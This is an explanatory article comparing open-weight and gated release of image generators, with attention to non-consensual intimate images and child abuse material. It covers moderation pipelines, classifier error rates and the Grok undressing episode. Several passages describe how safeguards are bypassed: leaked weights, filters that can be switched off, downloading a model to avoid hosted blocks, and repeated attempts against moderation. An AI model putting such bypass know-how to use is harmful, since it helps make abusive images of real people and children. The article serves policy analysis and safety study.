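# Trust-based and gated release of generative models

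## Two ways to release a generative model, and the reasoning behind each

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, video or sound, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Some developers publish the model itself, so that anyone can copy it and run it on their own computers. Others keep it on their own servers and let people send requests to it. The choice affects cost, research and competition, but much of the argument since 2022 has been about abuse. That argument has centred on sexual images: those of real people who never agreed to them, those of children, and the lawful ones that adults want to make for themselves.

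Preventing abuse is the developer's job if it keeps the model, but falls mainly to users and the community around them if it publishes the model.

### What a developer publishes or withholds

A model consists almost entirely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with an enormous set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to them. The best-known image generators of 2022 work by diffusion. They start from random dots and change the image step by step until it matches the prompt, and the weights determine each change. The code around the weights is short by comparison, so a person who has the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

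Making a model's weights costs far more than copying them. Stability AI, the London start-up behind the image model Stable Diffusion, used a cluster of 4,000 high-end graphics processors for about a month, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Estimates of the cost from Emad Mostaque, who founded and ran the company, ranged from $600,000 to $750,000. The resulting file was only a few gigabytes. The model could make a picture in seconds using about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

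Trust-based release means publishing a model's weights and relying on users and their community to prevent abuse. Hosted access means people can use the model only through a service that runs it, and the service can filter, log and refuse requests. A gated download differs from hosted access because it gives users the weights, leaving the developer with little more than a list of their names. The two are easy to confuse because both may require people to sign up and wait for approval.

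Few people who work with published weights use them unchanged. Most start from a general-purpose base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The set can be very small. In late 2022, the MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew compared that year's two big image releases and pointed to easy-to-use tools that could teach Stable Diffusion what a particular person looks like from three to five pictures.

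A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces the work of fine-tuning further. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The product BA is the same size as W, but the person training the adapter has to learn and store only the 16,000 numbers in B and A, under 2% of the original million. The resulting file is small enough to post on a website, and anyone who has the same base model can load it to get the new style, subject or face. The file does nothing without the base model, so the consequences of publishing a base model include what other people later train it to do.

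Hosts can also offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for its text model GPT-3.5. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that hosted fine-tuning tends to be more restrictive and costly, and that users can do only what the developer chooses to support.

### The steps between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed models from 2018 to 2022 on six levels by how their developers first released them. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models.

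| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except read what the developer chooses to show | Google's image model Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as the developer widens access and studies the risks | OpenAI's text model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Type prompts into a website or app and get results | Midjourney, an image generator |
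| Cloud or API | Call the model from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the operator tracks use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Obtain the weights, though not necessarily the training data | Meta's text model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain everything, including data, code and documentation | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

The step from API access to download matters most for abuse. Hosted and API access differ in convenience, but in both the operator keeps the weights and can cut a user off, so both count as hosted access in the broad sense. In the table rows below API access, the user holds a copy of the model. Whether the training data is also public matters a good deal to researchers but hardly at all to someone who wants to make an abusive picture.

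Solaiman treats gating as a separate decision, since a developer can restrict a website, an API or a download to approved people. Gating works best where the developer can revoke access. For downloads, Solaiman calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share files within their own circles without the developer seeing. Gating still makes a model somewhat harder to obtain, but early cases make it doubtful how much harder. The weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the first limited release, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the release of Meta's text model LLaMA in March 2023 as another case in which restrictions on access to the weights failed.

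### How the approaches parted in 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model. It kept the weights private and gave access to a limited number of trusted users. Casper and colleagues counted ten precautions, including curated training data, an independent team that looked for failures, a sign-up form asking for an email address and a reason, a waiting period, filters on prompts and finished images, and bans for users who entered too many suspicious prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes both human and automated monitoring, and a gradual expansion of access that led to a beta version in July.

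Running DALL·E 2 as a service let OpenAI count suspected violations. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported in May that users had made over 3 million images. The company's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations and closed the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and roughly 450 confirmed violations. These small numbers come from a favourable sample, since OpenAI had picked the first users and asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces. They also include only what its own systems detected. But the developer of a published model could not have produced even this count, because copies running on other people's computers send no usage data back.

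Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL·E 2 to produce particularly offensive images. Their evidence was suggestive but not a test, since it was mostly Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed, often losing their accounts in the process.

Stability AI also began with gated access. In the second week of August it offered the weights of Stable Diffusion, on request, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The weights then leaked. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* relays reports that users of an anonymous message board were soon making nude pictures of celebrities with the leaked copy, and that Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate". On 22 August the company published the weights for everyone. Willison's *Stable Diffusion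 is a really big deal* (2022) describes this as the difference from DALL·E: "they released the whole thing". The release came with a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses and a safety filter that users could switch off.

Stability AI also ran a hosted version on its own website, where it blocked sexual and violent prompts. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the downloadable model would come without those restrictions. The same model was therefore available in both ways at once, and a user whose prompt was blocked on the website could download the weights instead.

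### The premises of trust-based release

Mostaque defended the release in several interviews between August 2022 and January 2023. He never set out a formal argument in them, but he repeatedly used four premises, and most other defences of trust-based release rely on some version of these premises.

Mostaque expected most users to act lawfully. In an interview with the columnist Parmy Olson, which the Taipei Times (2022) carried, he said he expected 99% of users to have good intentions. In Vincent's *Anyone can use this AI art generator* (2022), an interview for The Verge, he predicted that the bad material would be "a very, very small percentage of the total use". The Decoder quoted him as saying that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird", but that many AI enthusiasts were condescending and "misguided in not trusting society". He offered no data for the 99% figure, and the way the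 company released the model made such data hard to collect.

Stability AI held users responsible for what they made. Mostaque told The Verge that it is "peoples' responsibility as to whether they are ethical, moral, and legal" in using the technology. Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) has a blunter version, "it is on the user to use it as they will", and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* also made users responsible for ethical and legal use. Most societies treat cameras and photo editors this way. A reader who replied to Casper and colleagues made that comparison and argued for leaving abuse to legislation and the police. But responsibility deters people only if a law covers the act and someone can find the person who did it. In August 2022, the law often didn't cover the act. TechCrunch's Kyle Wiggers, quoted by Mind Matters, noted that few laws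 dealt specifically with pornographic deepfakes.

One premise of trust-based release is that the community will notice abuse and curb it. Mostaque told Olson that he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters who discussed, on the chat service Discord, when the model would be safe to release. The company also invited the public to help improve its filter. He told The Decoder's source that, with hundreds of thousands of people building on the model, the net benefit would be immensely positive and the harms would be negated as billions came to use it. But discussing when to release a model does not police what people do with it afterwards, and Olson thought that its use would go "largely unpoliced". The first weeks offered little support for the premise. Enthusiasts set up several Reddit forums for pornography made with Stable Diffusion, and many posted nude pictures of celebrities.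 Reddit, rather than the community, shut down most of the forums under its own rule against non-consensual intimate images.

Central control concentrates power and blocks legitimate uses. Mostaque seems to have cared about this most. He told Olson that control should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, reports that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Ukraine, among other countries. Mostaque objected that if one such company were the only supplier of image models, a whole country would go without them. OpenAI replied that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to provide access in a way consistent with its mission. Fortune (2024) reported that when Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, he said he would work on the concentration of power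 in AI.

This last premise has support from people with no stake in Stability AI. Solaiman points out that cultures disagree about whether sexual content is harmful at all, that filters may fail to separate it from ordinary nudity, and that they may be unable to tell consensual images from non-consensual ones. A company that blocks all sexual content therefore blocks lawful users along with abusers, and blocking socially sensitive subjects can shut out entire groups of people. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed developer alone decides what is acceptable for everybody. However, Olson pointed out that publishing a file doesn't put anything under democratic control either, and *Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that wider access should not be confused with a public say in how the technology is governed.

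The four premises rested on an argument that open release was inevitable. Mostaque told The Verge that everyone keeps models private until one developer publishes, after which everyone has to follow, and he told Olson that the chaos "was coming anyway". Casper and colleagues granted that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but objected to the speed of release. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 2 and the open release of a comparable model, and every month of delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare.

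Mostaque conceded that for one kind of image, the good intentions of the 99% were not enough. He had asked The Verge, "Once you start filtering something, where do you stop?", though even then Stability AI said that it had removed illegal material from its training data. Fortune (2022) reported that by November 2022 he was telling users on Discord that the company had to stop people from generating either children or pornography, because a model capable of both was a recipe for disaster. Some users called this censorship.

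### The premises of gating

The case for keeping the weights also rests on four premises, and the first does not contradict what Mostaque said about the majority.

A small minority of users can do grave harm. Stability AI reported that over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day before the public release, or about 170 each. If Mostaque's 99% is exactly right and the remaining 1% worked at the average pace, those 100 people would have made 17,000 images a day. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a low rate of abuse is little reassurance when a tool is fast and popular. Harmless images also don't offset the harm to a person shown in an abusive one. Casper and colleagues describe a journalist who became the subject of a fake sex video. She then received death threats, someone published her home address, and she stopped writing for months.

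A developer cannot recall published weights. It can persuade sites to stop offering a file, but existing copies still work and people can share them directly. A developer can shut down a hosted service, however. When critics attacked the output of Galactica, a text model from Meta, the company took down its public demonstration within three days. Mistakes made when weights are published also persist, because a developer who later finds a way to make a model safer can apply it only to the next model.

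Only whoever hosts a generative model can see how it is used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a published model may run: the user's own machine, rented general-purpose computers, and platforms that specialise in running models. By default, the developer can't see how the model is used in any of these places. But the specialised platforms know which models they run, and could watch for abuse, alone or with the developer. A site that distributes adapters can likewise see what people upload and download, though not what they then make on their own computers.

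Gated release relies on the host to act on what it sees. OpenAI did so when it closed accounts in May 2022, but running the server doesn't compel a host to act. In the Grok episode of early 2026, for example, the hosted image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI produced sexualised pictures of real people on request. The Verge attributed the early caution of OpenAI and Google partly to concern for their corporate reputations. A company with a different reputation to protect, or a commercial reason to permit more, may choose differently. Casper and colleagues wanted tighter limits on access, but they also wrote that nobody should trust a small set of executives to be benevolent stewards of far more powerful systems.

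Careful hosting by one company can keep its own model from being abused, but it does little for potential victims if someone else publishes a model about as good. Casper and colleagues wrote that the weakest access link determines how accessible a technology is. They blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI, arguing that OpenAI had proved such a model possible and described much of its method, which made an imitation easier to fund and build.

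These eight premises are mostly claims about how users, communities and companies behave, so they can be tested against evidence gathered since 2022. Several are compatible. Nearly all users could mean well while the rest do terrible damage, and central control could have real drawbacks even if weights cannot be recalled. The two approaches conflict over whether communities and model-sharing sites curb abuse once a model is released, and whether hosts use the control they have.

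### Marginal risk

An abusive image made with a published model shows that the model can be used to do harm, but not that publishing it made things worse, since the same person might have used a photo editor or a hosted service with weak safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues devised a six-step test of marginal risk, which they define as the additional risk that society bears because of open models, compared with closed models, older technology or some other stated baseline. They applied the test to digitally altered NCII, sexual images of real people made or shared without consent.

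1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst has to say what the misuse is, who would carry it out and with what resources. For NCII the culprits are typically individuals, or groups that gather on services such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets are public figures and people they know.
2. **Establish the risk that exists without open models.** It was already substantial. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, face-swapping software had become popular, and by 2020 a single automated account on Telegram had turned out more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
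3. **Establish the existing defences.** The older software had spread too widely to withdraw, so the useful defences lay in distribution. Social media platforms could remove the images, and a non-profit scheme coordinated takedowns of known ones across several platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Here open models made a difference. Users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared the result, people without any skill could use it. Developers of closed models could enforce restrictions, whereas users of open models could easily get round them. Real incidents with identifiable victims had already happened.
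5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the addition.** Many image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so stopping the spread of the base models was not feasible. Acting against models specially adapted to make NCII, and against the images themselves, was both feasible and, in the authors' judgement, warranted.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already published. Offenders may also move to small, anonymous or encrypted services when larger ones take action.

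The paper concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that plausible defences seemed hard. The same six-step test found a low marginal risk for another misuse, the automated search for security flaws in software, partly because defenders can use the same tools. The paper also applied the test to seven earlier studies of different dangers and found six of the analyses incomplete. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Meta, so the group seems unlikely to have been biased against such models.

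The marginal risk of publishing a model depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with Photoshop, a published model that can learn a face from a few pictures adds a great deal of risk. Compared with a hosted service, the added risk depends on how well that service prevents misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer. Once one capable model is in circulation, a second of similar ability may add little risk, even though total abuse has not fallen. A developer could therefore truthfully cite low marginal risk each time it published another model.

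The test also gives a developer deciding on a release no way to weigh risks against benefits, as the authors say, and no way to account for dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Its fifth step does give a reason to look beyond the base model. If recalling the model is hopeless, the places to intervene are the adapters, the sites that host them and the services that spread the images.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the 25 authors, had also welcomed the first release of Stable Diffusion in Stability AI's announcement. In June 2026 Biderman took the view that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the one clear case in which closed models are safer than open ones. This is a notable concession from a long-standing advocate of open research. The 2024 paper went further, finding that open models also add considerable risk for non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. One difference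 is that nobody has a lawful use for CSAM, so a host can block it without taking anything legitimate away from users, whereas blocking all sexual images to prevent NCII also turns away adults who want to make lawful ones.

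## How a hosted service controls what its users make

A company that hosts an image model can check a request several times before anyone sees a picture, and it can act against the user afterwards. Suppose someone uploads a colleague's holiday photo to ChatGPT and asks for a sexual version. Large hosts now run a series of checks on such a request, each of which uses different information and fails in different ways.

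### One request, step by step

A hosted service's control starts with the account. Before a request arrives, the host has the user's email address, perhaps payment details, and a history of past requests. The history matters most, because twenty odd requests in an evening are far more telling than one. But an account is weak proof of identity. OpenAI acknowledges that some people it has banned for illegal activity try to return under new accounts, and its investigators look for them.

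The host knows less about who is making a request when it comes through another company's app, because the app's developer holds the account and may have thousands of users. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for making sure their users follow the law, and it describes identifiers that let OpenAI trace activity to a single user. OpenAI also bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem in their apps.

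The next control is a check on the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, describes running a language model over each request before the image model receives it. If the language model judges that the request breaks the rules, the service refuses it. A simpler check uses the free moderation model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which takes text or an image and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harmful content. Because a prompt check examines only words, it can miss a forbidden picture described in innocent language, or block a novelist or medical illustrator who has good reasons for using alarming language.

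Uploaded photos make moderation harder because a photo and a prompt may each be harmless alone but harmful together. A request to change the clothes in a picture is harmless if the picture shows a shop mannequin, but may not be if it shows a real person. OpenAI therefore analyses the prompt and the uploaded image together to find malicious edits. A photo can't show whether the person in it consented to the edit, so a host that wants to rule out non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has to refuse sexual edits of anyone who might be real, including users who upload pictures of themselves.

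Hosts also search uploads for CSAM in two ways. Hash matching reduces an image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. ROOST, which makes free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this method cannot detect new material, because it matches nothing on the list. For new material, hosts use classifiers, which are models trained to estimate how likely an image is to belong to a category. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends both kinds of tool to developers, along with fingerprint lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse. One of those lists covers AI-generated CSAM. Runway, which runs a video generator, says in *Our Approach to Child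 Safety* that it scans all material from users with both methods and uses further classifiers to detect attempts to create sexual content involving children.

If nothing has stopped the request, the image model makes a picture. At this stage, the only protection is what the model did or didn't learn in training. OpenAI used classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors, in the training data for Images 2.5. A model can in effect decline a request by returning a harmless picture instead of the one the user wanted.

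A second safety model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This check has the most information of the automatic checks because it examines the picture itself, so a disguised prompt no longer matters. The remaining errors come from pictures that are hard for anyone to judge, such as one of a young-looking adult.

The host can use its log to review requests after the event. OpenAI describes this kind of broader, "offline" monitoring, which can reveal a pattern that no single request would. Human reviewers also check some of what the automated systems flag, a combination that OpenAI (2025) describes. People understand context better than classifiers do, but they are slow and the work can harm them. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) lists protecting investigators from large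 amounts of traumatic material as a benefit of automated detection.

Penalties vary between hosts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. The service warns them, points them towards help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Runway's stated rule is harsher, with a permanent ban for any violation of its prohibition on sexual content involving children.

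American companies send their reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. OpenAI says that a report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child, and that NCMEC reviews it and passes it to the police. One user or image can lead to several reports, so a host's yearly total is not a count of offenders.

### How much gets through

OpenAI tested this chain for Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI also tested the older Images 2.0 for comparison. Each prompt ended in a harmless picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the user would have seen.

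| Prompts | Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All subjects | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All subjects | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

About three quarters of all the prompts led to a harmless picture that didn't need blocking, compared with only 10% to 15% of the sexual prompts. OpenAI blocked nearly all the other sexual prompts. The blocks happen on its servers, outside the weights, so anyone who obtained the weights of such a model would get it without the blocks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the blocked prompts would have produced a sexual picture if they hadn't been blocked, so readers can't tell from the table how much protection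 would be left.

The failure rates are low, but the test was probably small. The three rates for sexual prompts match one, two and four forbidden pictures getting through in a set of 193 prompts, though a multiple of 193 would also fit. If the set was that small, the fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is a difference of three pictures, and one failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how often forbidden pictures got through. It also warns that the automated grading may contain errors.

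It isn't clear which category in these results would include a sexual picture of a real person. OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures and attempts to trick the system. In that mixed category, Sunburst failed 1.64% of the time and Flare 1.53%. Sexual images of children have no separate row, although OpenAI mentions separate evaluations for risks to minors. Images 2.6 followed in November 2026, so all these figures describe the previous version.

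A rate per prompt also understates what a persistent user can do. If every attempt had an independent 0.52% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each refusal might do better. If the host uses account records to suspend users after five blocked requests, the chance falls to under 3%, again assuming independent attempts.

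### Why most flags can be wrong

Every prompt in OpenAI's test was an attempt to break the rules, but in ordinary use nearly every picture is allowed. A flag from the same classifier is therefore less likely to be correct there than it was in the test.

If 1 in 10,000 of 10 million images is illegal, there are 1,000 illegal images and 9,999,000 lawful ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones would flag 990 illegal images and about 10,000 lawful ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

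The general formula needs three numbers. Let *p* be the share of all images that are illegal, *r* the share of illegal images that the classifier catches (its recall), and *f* the share of lawful images that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is the classifier's precision:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example, *rp* is 0.000099 and *f*(1 − *p*) is about 0.001, roughly ten times as much. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because lawful images are far more common than unlawful ones.

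A test on a prepared set of images can hide this. If half the images are illegal, *p* is 0.5 and the same classifier has a precision of 99.9%.

A host that wants more than 9% of its flags to be right can raise the score at which the classifier flags an image. If a stricter threshold cuts wrong flags to 0.01% of lawful images but also lowers recall to 90%, the host has about 1,900 flags to review and nearly half are right, but it misses 100 illegal images instead of 10. Better classifiers reduce this trade-off but don't remove it.

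Checking in stages helps more. If the prompts and account histories narrow the search to a group in which 1 image in 100 is illegal, the original classifier's flags within that group are right about 91% of the time. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the classifier does as well on suspicious requests as on ordinary ones. The narrowing also misses any illegal image that came from an innocent-looking prompt and a clean account. Still, the calculation explains why hosts use several imperfect checks. It also makes the result from DALL·E 2's preview in 2022, when reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, look less like a software failure.

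The number of flags is a separate problem. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At the invented rates above, a service of that size would produce about 4.4 million flags a week. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 12,000 hours, the weekly work of 300 full-time staff, and most of the flagged images would be lawful.

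### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Outsiders have mostly had to do this arithmetic with invented numbers, because the makers of CSAM classifiers published so little about how well their products work. Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. The overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using come from Google and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a competing classifier with a model card, a document describing how a model was built, how it performs and where it falls short. ROOST describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier.

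Training data is the first obstacle to building such a tool, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier also separately flags CSAM that may be AI-generated, which could matter a good deal to investigators, who need to know whether there is a child to find.

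OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a held-out test set, and online, on images that users had uploaded. In the online evaluation, it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. That would roughly double precision (the share of flags that are correct), which agrees with OpenAI's own description, and halve the number of flagged images to review. How many flags would still be wrong depends on the existing tool's precision. Doubling it from 9% would leave about 82% of flags wrong, compared with about 20% if it started at 40%.

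Three companies tested the tool before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These figures are not comparable because fal measured precision at a strict threshold, SafetyKit measured recall for one kind of material, and invideo AI's figure depends partly on what it bans people for. Fal's 72% implies, by the formula above, either very few false alarms or a stream of images in which CSAM is much more common than 1 in 10,000.

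The most troubling result is that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups OpenAI reported. At those rates, the classifier would miss about 390 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for each of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that the finding applies to real cases only if the test set resembles them. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish such figures.

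Camille François, who wrote that assessment with four others, works at ROOST, which connected its own software to the classifier at launch. Their favorable response to the model card therefore comes partly from a partner, although they discussed the racial gap at length.

According to ROOST, OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that it has not been tested on video. The classifier therefore offers little assurance to a video host. OpenAI also explains that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, for the reason shown in the worked example. It calls for shared, independent tests of all such systems.

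OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only to organisations that apply and are approved. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both for organisations that could not build a review system themselves. If the classifier were entirely open, an abuser could keep altering an image until it passed.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

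These tools protect people only if the host uses them. xAI's system, Grok, is available inside the social network X. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures posted on the network with one click. Use of Grok's image generator surged on 29 December, and many people used it to digitally undress women whose photos were on X.

The best-known measurement is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. This scales up to about 3 million images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. To count sexualised images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and then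 checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

The sample was large enough that chance hardly affects the bigger figure, for which a 95% margin of error would be about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is based on 101 images, and its range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool is a larger source of error. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95%. The true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on whether the tool mostly missed sexualised images or mostly over-counted them.

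The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations. The researchers didn't have the prompts or the original photos, so they would have counted a beach picture that a woman asked Grok to improve in the same way as a picture of a woman whom a stranger had used Grok to undress. They would also have counted images that were already sexualised before Grok altered them. The 3 million is therefore not an estimate of NCII. Consent is irrelevant to the 23,000 images of children, but "sexualised" is broader than the legal definitions of CSAM, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing material that might be illegal.

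*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a lower estimate, which peaks at 6,700 non-consensual intimate images an hour, or nearly two a second. The 3 million images average about 11,400 an hour, well above that peak. The estimates probably differ because the 3 million includes swimwear of every kind, while the lower estimate counts only non-consensual intimate images.

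On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, the company restricted the feature to paying users. On 14 January, 16 days after the surge began, it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. The first change reduced the number of people who could use the feature and presumably meant that the company had payment details for those who still could, but it did not forbid anything. Only the second change dealt with the abuse itself. The sample ends on 8 January, so it cannot show how well either change worked.

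The episode supports the view that hosting lets a company stop abuse but does not make it willing to. The company was able to change the feature for all its users, but according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, it acted because of outside pressure. Lack of know-how is a poor excuse for the delay, because OpenAI had put filters on DALL·E 2 in 2022. Researchers got some NSFW images past those filters, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues wrote in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

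Hosting can make abuse worse when safeguards are missing. A person who wants to misuse published weights has to install software or find someone who has. On X, the tool, the victims' photos and the audience were all in one place.

Grok is not an isolated case. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google app stores, none of which advertised itself as an undressing tool. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures and without trying to get around any safeguards. They found no technical protection against this in 70% of the apps (80% of those from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's). Most of the apps they studied also had no specific term prohibiting such use. An app's developer, like a host, decides what checks to put between the user and the model.

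Small companies may lack the money and staff for safeguards as much as the will to add them. ROOST observes that classifiers for new CSAM have often been prohibitively expensive and that many developers have no full-time safety staff. Anyone can become a host by putting a published model behind a web page, for instance as a Space on Hugging Face. Hosted services therefore range from OpenAI's, with its chain of checks, to a hobbyist's page with none, so the results for Images 2.5 are very weak evidence about the typical host.

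### The cost to lawful users

A stricter host will also turn away more people who have done nothing wrong. It is hard to say how many, because OpenAI tested Images 2.5 only with prompts meant to break its rules and reports no rate of wrongful refusals. A service that refused every request would get a perfect score on that test, since it would show no forbidden pictures. At 4 billion images a week, refusing one harmless request for every thousand images made would mean more than half a million wrongful refusals a day. Those refusals may not fall evenly. Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research that found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filters.

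This kind of control also requires the host's software to examine every prompt, upload and finished picture, including the vast majority that are innocent, because the host can't tell in advance which ones are not. In the worked example, a reviewer would have to look at ten lawful pictures to find one illegal one, and some of the ten might be family photos. A user could lose their account by mistake, or at worst be named in a report to the police. The mistake might also affect them on other platforms, as OpenAI has begun exchanging signals about child exploitation with other companies' platforms through a programme called Lantern. Most people would accept some intrusion to protect children, but it is harder to justify the same scrutiny for every rule a company has.

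Some of those rules have nothing to do with abuse. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 lists religious satire among the things its safeguards should prevent. Such satire is legal in many countries and a crime in others, so a single policy can't suit both. Political images are a separate category, in which the service blocked about 9% of Sunburst's test prompts. Hosts also differ in how much lawful adult content they allow. A user who dislikes one company's rules can try another host, but the detection market is so concentrated that two hosts may well run the same classifier and make the same mistakes. The user can also download a model and run it at home, where none of these checks apply unless the developer managed to build a safeguard into the weights.

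## What developers can build in before they publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to finish its safety work first, because it can't check users' prompts or close their accounts afterward. It can attach conditions to the release or include a filter with the files. It can also choose what the model learns in training, or try to remove an ability it already has. Only some of these safeguards still work on a computer the developer doesn't control.

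### Licences and shipped filters

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under an Open Responsible AI Licence (OpenRAIL). Conventional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. OpenRAIL licences also let people use, change and share a model freely, but they forbid a list of harmful uses. The developer could in principle sue a user who breaks these terms.

The developer would seldom learn of a breach on someone's home computer. Kamachee and colleagues call such licence terms "effectively unenforceable" for models with published weights. That seems right for individuals but a little too strong for businesses. A company that sells an app built on the model is easy to identify and has something to lose, and a model-sharing site can cite the licence when it removes a file. A licence therefore probably restrains the people who are easiest to find, and they are seldom the ones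 making abusive pictures in private.

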